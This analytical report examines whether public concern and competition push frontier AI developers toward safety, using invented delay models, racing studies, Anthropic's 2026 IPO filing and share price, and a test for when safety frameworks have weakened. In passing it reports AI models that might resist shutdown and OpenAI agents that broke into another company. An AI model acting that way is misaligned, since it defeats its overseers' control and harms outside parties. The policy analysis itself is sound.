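Outside concern and competition can both affect the same decision. In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model, and its safety team asks for six more weeks of testing.

- Each week of delay costs the developer $100 million.
- The testing cuts the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points.
- An incident would cost the developer $10 billion plus $40 billion × s, where s is the strength of outside concern, from 0 to 1.

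The $10 billion is what the developer would lose even if nobody outside cared. The rest is what outsiders would add through cancelled contracts, fines, lawsuits and resignations. The delay pays if:

0.02 × ($10 billion + $40 billion × s) > 6 × the weekly cost

| Outside concern (s) | Cost of an incident | Expected saving from the delay | Result if the developer waits alone | Result if rivals also wait |
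|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $18 billion | $360 million | −$240 million | +$120 million |
| 0.6 | $34 billion | $680 million | +$80 million | +$440 million |

If the developer waits and its rivals don't, the delay costs $600 million, so it loses money at s = 0.2, breaks even at 0.5 and makes money at 0.6. If rivals also wait, fewer customers leave, and the cost falls to $40 million a week, or $240 million in all. The delay then makes money at any s above 0.05, including 0.2, so a reliable agreement among rivals could replace most of the outside concern.

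In this example, a change in concern affects the decision only if it crosses the break-even point. A fall from 1 to 0.6 would not change the decision, but a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 would reverse it. Premise 3 could therefore be true even if most declines in concern had no visible effect. The decision also depends on how much the developer thinks the testing would reduce the risk. If the testing cut the risk by only 1 point, the delay would lose money even at s = 1. If it cut the risk by 3 points, the delay would pay once s passed 0.25. So a developer that finds something alarming in its own model may delay even if public opinion hasn't changed.

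### Why rivals find it hard to wait together

Developers have a reason to agree to wait together, because it is much cheaper than waiting alone. Askell and colleagues analysed this kind of cooperation with a table of four outcomes, depending on whether each of two companies cooperates on safety. The same table for the invented example, with s = 0.2 and two developers of equal size, shows one developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing on schedule.

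| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +120 | −240 |
| Developer releases | +360 | 0 |

Waiting alone costs a developer $60 million a week more than waiting together. The +360 also assumes that customers take this money to the rival, so a developer that releases alone can expect to collect the same $60 million a week for six weeks.

Each developer makes $120 million if both wait and nothing if both release. But whatever its rival does, a developer makes $240 million more by releasing, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. At s = 0.6, a developer makes more by waiting, whatever its rival does. It makes $440 million rather than $360 million if the rival waits, and $80 million rather than nothing if the rival releases.

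Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when each is confident the other will, when both gain a lot by cooperating, when a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating, and when both lose a lot if neither cooperates. At s = 0.2, confidence alone would not be enough, because a developer would still release even if it were certain its rival would wait. Reducing the gain from cheating would work. If the rival could notice an early release and follow within a week, the developer that released early would make $60 million and give up the $120 million from waiting together.

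This helps explain why some industries don't race to the bottom. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers make them bear much more of the cost of an unsafe product. They also compare two schemes in which companies police one another. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The White House accord has no such penalties.

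*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether developers could slow down without outside pressure. It models two firms that care only about profit and would both lose their profits in a disaster. The danger grows as the leading firm's technology moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high enough, restraint is stable and racing flat out is not. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If the firms start level, with technology at the limit of what safety research can handle, both do better to keep pace with that research once the danger exceeds the extra growth in profits from racing. For example, if racing raised profits by 10% a year and keeping pace raised them by 5%, the threshold would be a hazard equivalent to 5% a year.

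Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, but in their model, teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. When firms can react, a firm that sees its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too. Even then, more openness isn't always better, because in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that can quickly detect a rival's decision to stop may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

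Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In his model, each developer keeps the whole benefit of going faster but bears only part of the added danger. Three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and calls them illustrative, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. He also applied the model to the White House accord and concluded that its audits could make development safer but would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before.

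There is little evidence on how real people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

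If developers behaved like these players, harsher public punishment for accidents would affect them less than the invented example suggests, and rivals' conduct would affect them more. But the analysis of rivals' moves was exploratory, and a company with lawyers and a risk department may consider a larger penalty more carefully than people playing a game do.

### Safety work that needs no outside concern

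Critics of premise 2 can say that developers would do much of this work anyway. Some leaders believe the dangers are real and would test for them even if the public had never heard of AI. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to analyse a worst case, but say they don't find the assumption plausible. Customers also want products that work, and a reader in the *AI arms race* discussion argued that a team has to make its AI safe in at least some respects for it to be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems among the reasons competition doesn't always reduce safety.

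These motives limit premise 2 but don't refute it, since outside concern need only be part of the explanation. Product quality accounts for only a narrow kind of safety. A model that deletes its user's files will lose sales, but one that helps a stranger make a pathogen may not. Leaders' convictions account for more, but even a committed leader has to cover the $600 million. In the invented example, if the leader believes that the testing cuts the risk by 3 points instead of 2, the outside concern needed to make the delay pay falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Even then, the delay would lose $300 million if there were no outside concern.

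Separating the two explanations would require a case in which concern changed but the developer's beliefs about its models did not. Such cases are rare because developers usually learn something from the incidents that alarm the public.

### Visible and effective safety effort

Concerned outsiders reward the safety work they can see, such as published frameworks, test reports, advisory boards and announcements. Safety work is effective if it lowers the chance of an incident or limits the damage. Work can be both visible and effective, such as a thorough test with published results. But a company can also publish a framework and ignore it, or improve its internal monitoring without telling anyone.

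Concern can even make a developer less careful if visible effort costs little. Suppose the developer in the example faces s = 0.6 and would therefore wait. It then spends $5 million on an impressive safety report, which persuades people to treat any future incident as bad luck and punish the developer as if s were 0.4. The expected saving from the delay falls from $680 million to $520 million, which is less than the delay's $600 million cost. The developer therefore releases on schedule, and its reputation improves even though the product is more dangerous than it would have been after the delay.

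How likely this is depends on who applies the pressure. Customers and casual readers of the news see little beyond the announcements. Staff can compare a report with what the company does, a court can order it to hand over documents, and an independent auditor can make effective effort visible. The federal subpoenas of October 2026 sought records of safeguards as well as marketing, so a glossy report alone would not have answered them. Publishing a promise also exposes a company to later criticism, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Visible effort can therefore lead to effective effort if someone with access checks it.

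### When people fear for their jobs

A developer can't calm fears about jobs or electricity bills by testing whether its model would help build a weapon. Money spent on retraining programmes, cheaper power for nearby residents or lobbying would address those fears better. In the invented example, s covers only concern that would make a safety incident more expensive, which may be much smaller than the concern that polls measure.

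Concern about safety can't be entirely separated from other resentment of AI companies, though. A customer or juror who already resents these companies, for whatever reason, may be harsher on a company if its model breaks into a bank's systems. Fear for jobs can also make it easier to organise against the industry, since a campaign about AI and work recruits people who might later support a safety law. That strengthens the threat of legislation that Maxwell and colleagues describe, but only if legislators put safety requirements into the resulting bill.

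## What delay costs developers and what a reputation for safety earns

The developer in the invented example lost $100 million for each week it waited. Real developers seldom publish enough to check such a number, but Anthropic had to before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, because American law requires a prospectus describing the company's finances and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to regulators. It published the prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

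### How fast revenue is growing

| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | Press report about a private company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than $12 billion | What OpenAI expected in mid-2025, from the same report |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year result in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Quarterly result in the prospectus, unaudited |
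| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Quarterly result in the prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Quarterly result in the prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Run rate |

The OpenAI figures come from a Reuters report covered in Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). They show rapid growth but are too old to compare with Anthropic's 2026 results, and OpenAI does not have to publish accounts while it remains private. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives Anthropic's annual and quarterly results in its company profile, *Anthropic*.

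A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) rightly warns that this differs from annual revenue. Anthropic was earning nearly $7 billion a month by the end of October, but it had earned only about $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

Most of the growth came from customers who were already paying. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would a year later have been spending roughly $900.

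### What six weeks would cost Anthropic

Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni (2026) reported this from a draft of the prospectus in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They also noted that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

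The October figures suggest roughly what a delay might cost. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion that month, or about $2.3 billion a week. If a delay put the company six weeks behind, its run rate would be about $13.5 billion lower than otherwise, and it would lose about $260 million of revenue a week until it caught up. Not all of that would have been profit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after paying for computing to serve customers, partners' fees and marketing. At that rate, the loss would be about $170 million a week, so the invented $100 million was a reasonable order of magnitude.

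This estimate is too high if some of the growth would have happened without a new model, and too low if customers left for a rival during the delay. A delay in training wouldn't reduce sales until months later, when the new model would have gone on sale.

Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, which makes a short delay cheaper. Less than a third of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. If a delay frees some of that computing capacity, the company could use it to serve customers it would otherwise have turned away. Some existing investors expected a slower schedule to leave near-term earnings unharmed because demand for the existing models was so strong, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar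 Market Debut To November*. Those investors had an interest in sounding relaxed because they were about to sell shares to the public, or at least see them priced.

A long delay would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, which is twice what Anthropic earned in the previous year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the first payments. But it needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the rest, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic signed these contracts expecting rapid growth, and they leave it less free to choose slower growth.

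Delay may also slow later models, because Anthropic uses each version of Claude to help build the next. Citing the amended prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the value of the company's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic calculated that value at the prices it charges customers, so the figure is a better measure of how much the company uses Claude than of what that use is worth. Still, if a new model would have made researchers twice as productive, a six-week delay loses the company six weeks of extra work as well as six weeks of sales. Anthropic would therefore lose the most by slowing its use of AI to build AI, which it acknowledged in the same document could pose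 a considerable safety risk.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei said in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI that the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how close his rivals were. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) similarly warned that the lead Anthropic held over OpenAI and xAI in June "could be fleeting", particularly because Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion.

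Customers can switch quickly between AI developers. Sacra found that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, which a customer can cut at any time, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the total. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

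Open-weight models add to the pressure. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own computers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies now host it in the United States for customers. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. A customer who dislikes Claude's price or restrictions can therefore use a cheaper model that no developer can withdraw.

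Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens to a developer that falls behind. Its revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames several Claude models that users disliked and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Astra came out in September, the last month of the quarter, so it can't explain most of the slowdown. Price cuts explain little of it either. Anthropic estimated that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52%. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.

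Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in a quarter when it was supposedly losing ground. Because the market was growing so fast, Anthropic could survive falling somewhat behind for a few months. Falling behind would be more dangerous in a market that had stopped growing, because a developer could then gain customers only by taking them from a rival.

### Use despite distrust

Many people who worry about AI use it anyway. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 56% of respondents had recently used AI tools and 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents were in both groups, and the true overlap was probably larger. Public concern could make delay worthwhile for developers if worried people stopped buying AI.

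People can have good reasons to use something they think is bad for society. A student who refuses to use a chatbot does nothing to stop AI-assisted cyberattacks, and she may fall behind classmates who use one. Many workers' employers make the decision for them. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and an employee's distrust costs Anthropic little as long as Deloitte keeps paying.

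Anthropic is better protected from public distrust than a company that sells mainly to individuals. About 11,900 customers supplied 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest. OpenAI told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, which would make it more exposed if that is still true. Individuals also matter to Anthropic indirectly. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company told investors that people who try Claude on their own often persuade their employers to adopt it. If people became less willing to try Claude, Anthropic might later lose some business sales.

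Use did not visibly collapse after the summer's incidents. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. Some people may still have left over safety, but total users can't show whether concern reduced demand, because a service can lose thousands of worried users and gain more for other reasons. Detecting those losses would require comparing cancellations at OpenAI with those at its rivals before and after the disclosure, or asking people who cancelled why they did.

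### Whether buyers pay for safety

Amodei has argued for years that safety and sales go together. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, qualities he also thinks are necessary to avoid disaster. Anthropic was more cautious with investors, telling them it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It didn't disclose how much it spends on safety. In a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6% of its research computing, according to Wang and Soni.

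Anthropic's success with businesses is consistent with Amodei's claim, but a simpler explanation is that Claude writes good code. According to Sacra, customers move work between Anthropic and OpenAI based on performance, price and how well a model fits their other software. Sacra describes one customer, the legal software company Spellbook, that moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it. Showing that buyers pay for safety would require evidence that they choose the safer of two equally capable models, or pay more for it.

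Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, comes closest to a case in which caution was profitable. Anthropic restricts access to approved users, yet The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits the model with part of the company's growth in early 2026. Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, which gave customers ample reason to buy it. So a developer can restrict a dangerous model and still make money, but nothing suggests that customers wanted the restriction, and some clearly wanted the opposite. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two versions. One of them, Mythos 5.1, has different safeguards and is reserved for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

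Developers can also lose customers because of safeguards. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some may have broken rules unrelated to safety, but strict enforcement would mean giving up at least part of that money.

The company had already lost one customer over limits on use. In February 2026, during a dispute about using Claude for military purposes and mass surveillance, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until officials lifted the restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could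 Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that government contracts supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but that the company feared officials' hostility could also drive away commercial customers. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the February order, so any loss of commercial customers was small compared with the growth in demand. That growth doesn't show that customers admired the company's stand, because they may not have cared about it.

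### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the Reuters report *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and other rights to shares.

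Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how worried the company is. The sale went well despite what Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* described as growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of stricter regulation under a Democratic Congress. Investors may have thought the risks remote, and may also have reasoned that it would hardly matter which shares they owned in a catastrophe.

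On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety goals. The shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, but there are several other possible causes. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment website, lists three:

- The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indices at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares that join it, whatever they think of the company.
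- Investors were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations.
- There were reports that Anthropic was about to announce something about the security of encryption.

The website is not an especially authoritative source, but the share prices it gives support the same point. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, and by the following Friday's close they had risen 24% from that low without any announcement of a delay. Monday was only the seventh day of trading. To judge whether news moved a share price, economists usually use several months of trading to estimate how much the price moves on an ordinary day, and subtract the movement of the market as a whole. Anthropic had no such history, and its share price swung wildly in the first few days.

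The rise was also probably too large for a six-week delay to explain. It added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value, more than five times the company's revenue over the previous year. Even if the announcement did move the price, investors may have been responding to something other than the added safety. Amodei also called for a law that would slow the whole industry, which could protect Anthropic's lead. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the company was doing better than they had assumed.

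Wang and Soni had reported that some analysts thought no leading developer would slow down and risk giving its rivals an advantage. Anthropic did slow down, at least briefly, and its share price rose that day. This is slight evidence against the belief that investors will punish any developer that slows down. But good news on other matters could have hidden a fall that the delay alone would have caused.

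Investors may eventually find a better way to value caution. One suggestion in the Miami Herald is to estimate what a developer would earn if it had to pause or a regulator forced it to stop, and to value companies with weaker safety controls at a lower multiple of their revenue. Stronger controls would then raise a company's value by making a forced stop less likely. But investors have limited power over Anthropic. According to thezvi, its founders collectively hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Shareholders who wanted faster releases could not outvote the founders, but they could sell their shares and lower the price. That would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reward staff.

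### Whether safety rules protect the largest developers

Large developers might profit from safety rules even if customers and investors never paid extra for safety. Many of the costs of testing, audits and incident reports don't depend on a company's size. If a law cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of its revenue for the year to September 2026, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor everyone who downloads a model or take it back afterwards, so a law that required either could prevent them from publishing models. American companies that offer access to Kimi K3 might have to stop, and some of their customers would presumably move to Claude or ChatGPT.

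The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in a 2023 essay, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who could sell it illegally without competition from shops. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who want a government-approved cartel. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a similar strategy in October 2025. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes critics who believed Amodei wanted to slow AI down and shut out the competition. Andreessen has a commercial interest in the question, since he invests in start-ups and helped fund the campaign against state AI laws.

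One reply is that sincere concern and commercial advantage can coincide. The Baptists in Yandle's example really did oppose alcohol, and the bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists wrong. The head of an AI company can likewise fear the technology and be pleased that a rule would hurt rivals more than his own company. Whether the rule would make anyone safer depends on what it requires, and his motives are little evidence either way. Lawmakers can reduce the harm to competition by exempting small companies, as California did in SB 53.

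Amodei's record somewhat supports the sincere explanation. By mid-2025 he was campaigning against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic was then unprofitable, with annualised revenue of nearly $4.5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $12 billion that year. He was asking for rules before his company led the market, although it was already far larger than the start-ups that such rules might exclude. Large developers also disagreed about what would benefit them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to the campaign for lighter regulation, which would be odd if strict rules clearly benefited big companies.

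The argument explains support for laws better than it explains voluntary restraint, because a law also burdens rivals, while a promise to pause burdens only the company that makes it. thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic was willing to admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did, which is what a company protecting its position would prefer. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training. The delay could still serve a commercial purpose if it helped persuade Congress to impose a similar one on everyone, the tactic that Innes and Sam thought some polluters might use.

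## How to tell whether a safety commitment has weakened

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind for widening its safety framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models. In the same report, it told the company to reverse its "backsliding" on promises to pause. These judgments are consistent because a framework contains many promises, and a developer can strengthen some while weakening others. Anyone who claims that falling concern weakened a commitment therefore has to say which promise changed and what the developer can now do that it couldn't before.

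### What counts as weakening

To show that a revision has weakened a commitment, a critic has to describe at least one realistic situation in which the developer could do something, or fail to do something, that would have broken the old wording but complies with the new. The comparison covers only what the developer has promised, which is a separate matter from whether the old promise was wise, why the developer changed it, or whether anyone is now in more danger.

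People often confuse clarifying a commitment with weakening it. A developer that promised to test its models "regularly" and now promises to test them every three months has clarified its promise without gaining any new freedom. Changing the promise to every five years would weaken it, because nobody would have taken "regularly" to mean that.

A developer may also replace one safeguard with another that protects against the same danger. This counts as weakening, since the developer can now skip the old safeguard. But reporting only the loss would be misleading, because the new safeguard may work as well or better.

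A developer can fail to comply with a safety commitment without changing its wording, for example by releasing a model without running a test it promised. A reader who compares only the published versions of the framework will miss this.

A developer that publishes no safety results may still have tested thoroughly. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 AI agents, based on information available up to the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 they gave no data from outside testing. Not publishing breaks a commitment only if the developer promised to publish, as the French developer Mistral did when it signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral still had no public safety framework in June 2026.

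### A test in four steps

1. Put the old and new wording side by side, including the definitions, the exceptions and the list of models covered.
2. Look for an action that the old wording forbids and the new wording allows. If there is none, the commitment has not weakened.
3. Look for a new duty that guards against the same danger, and ask whether it would prevent the action found in step 2 or make it less harmful.
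4. Check what the developer did before and after the change.

Which models a commitment covers can matter as much as what it promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, made promises only about models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The September version was stricter for a company far behind OpenAI, which could have signed the July version without it applying to any of its models.

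A developer's conduct doesn't change the answer to step 2, but it helps show how much the change mattered. A developer may keep meeting an old standard after it stops promising to, or may never have met it. Timing also matters, because a developer gains more from rewriting a rule a week before it would have stopped a release than from rewriting it years earlier.

### Three invented clauses

| Subject | Old wording | New wording |
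|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside experts will test every model for at least four weeks before release. | Outside experts will test every model for at least two weeks before release. |
| Theft | We will keep model weights only on computers with no internet connection. | We will encrypt model weights, and two employees must approve any access to them. |
| Pausing | We will stop training any model that becomes too dangerous. | We will publish a risk report every three months. An outside reviewer will check it, and our board must vote before training continues. |

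The testing clause has weakened. A release after three weeks of testing would break the old wording but comply with the new, and the developer has added nothing in return. If it gave experts five weeks before the change and still does, its practice is the same, but it has no obligation to continue when a rival is about to release a competing model.

The theft clause now lets the developer keep weights on a computer connected to the internet, which counts as a weakening under step 2 because it makes them easier for a foreign hacker to steal. Under step 3, the policy also has a new duty meant to prevent theft. A dishonest employee, who could have copied the weights alone under the old rule, now needs an accomplice. Whether the policy as a whole protects the weights less well depends on which of these thieves is more likely to try.

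The pausing clause is the hardest to judge, because the company has replaced a strict but vague promise with a modest one that outsiders can check. The promise has weakened, since the board can now vote to keep training a model that the company itself considers too dangerous, which the old promise prohibited. But the old promise was easy to evade, because the company alone decided what "too dangerous" meant.

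Suppose the company trains ten models that ought to be stopped. Under the old wording, it might admit the danger twice and stop twice. Under the new wording, public reports and an outside reviewer might persuade the board to stop four times, which would make the public safer even though the promise is weaker. But if the board treated the reports as a formality and stopped only once, the public would be less safe. Nobody can tell from the wording which would happen, and it might take years to tell from the company's conduct. Outsiders would at least notice a missing report within three months, whereas they might never have been able to prove that the company had broken the old promise.

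When a company revises a safety commitment, critics often point to an action that is now allowed while the company points to a new duty, and both describe the revision correctly.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers the twelve published by December 2025. Sixteen companies had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework, and four more joined later, so at least eight of the twenty had not yet published one.

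| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Levels of dangerous capability that call for stricter safeguards | 9 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
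| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

The dangers these frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. All twelve companies also said they would update their frameworks. A developer that follows its own procedure for revisions can therefore weaken every other promise in its framework without breaking any of them.

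METR's counts show what kinds of promise exist but not how strong they are. For example, a company gets credit for oversight if it says it intends to set some up. The counts also depend on how the reader interprets each policy. METR counted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting development, while the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to pause in the same version. The two sources would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether DeepMind still had such a promise at the end of 2025, so neither is a substitute for reading the framework itself.

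### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports for 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned.

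The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

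| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
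| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scored above a C+ in either edition. Four companies' grades fell and one rose, but changes in the method may explain some of this apparent decline in safety practice. The summer edition had one new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and both indicators gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. xAI, whose grade fell from D to F, did not return the questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+.

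The overall grades are also a poor guide to whether promises have weakened. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and kept its C+. Even if the reviewers had lowered its grades for safety frameworks and existential safety by a full letter each, its overall score would have fallen by 0.33, to 2.33, which is still a C+. Meta's grade rose even though the institute named it among the companies that had retreated from their promises.

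### The changes behind the "moving goalpost" charge

The reviewers called the retreat from promises to pause a "moving goalpost". They based this on changes in wording at four companies, which the institute set out in its evidence for the panel.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
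| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "Would" put release or development on hold | First "may" put them on hold, then no such commitment |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical level of risk, "do not release" at the high level | "Develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations" |

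Three of the four changes clearly meet the definition of weakening. If Anthropic has no significant lead, it may now train a model that its safeguards can't handle. DeepMind may carry on in a situation where it had said it would stop. OpenAI may lower its requirements in response to a rival's actions, but only if it publicly admits doing so, judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It still promises to halt development of a model at its most dangerous level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

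Meta's case is less clear. Under the earlier framework, quoted in METR's comparison, Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical level "and cannot be mitigated". Little has changed if the new wording requires mitigations that work, because Meta still can't develop a model it is unable to make safe. But if any mitigation will do, Meta can now continue developing such a model, which it had ruled out before. The institute treats the change as the loss of Meta's only firm promise to halt, and Meta has at least made the promise harder to enforce.

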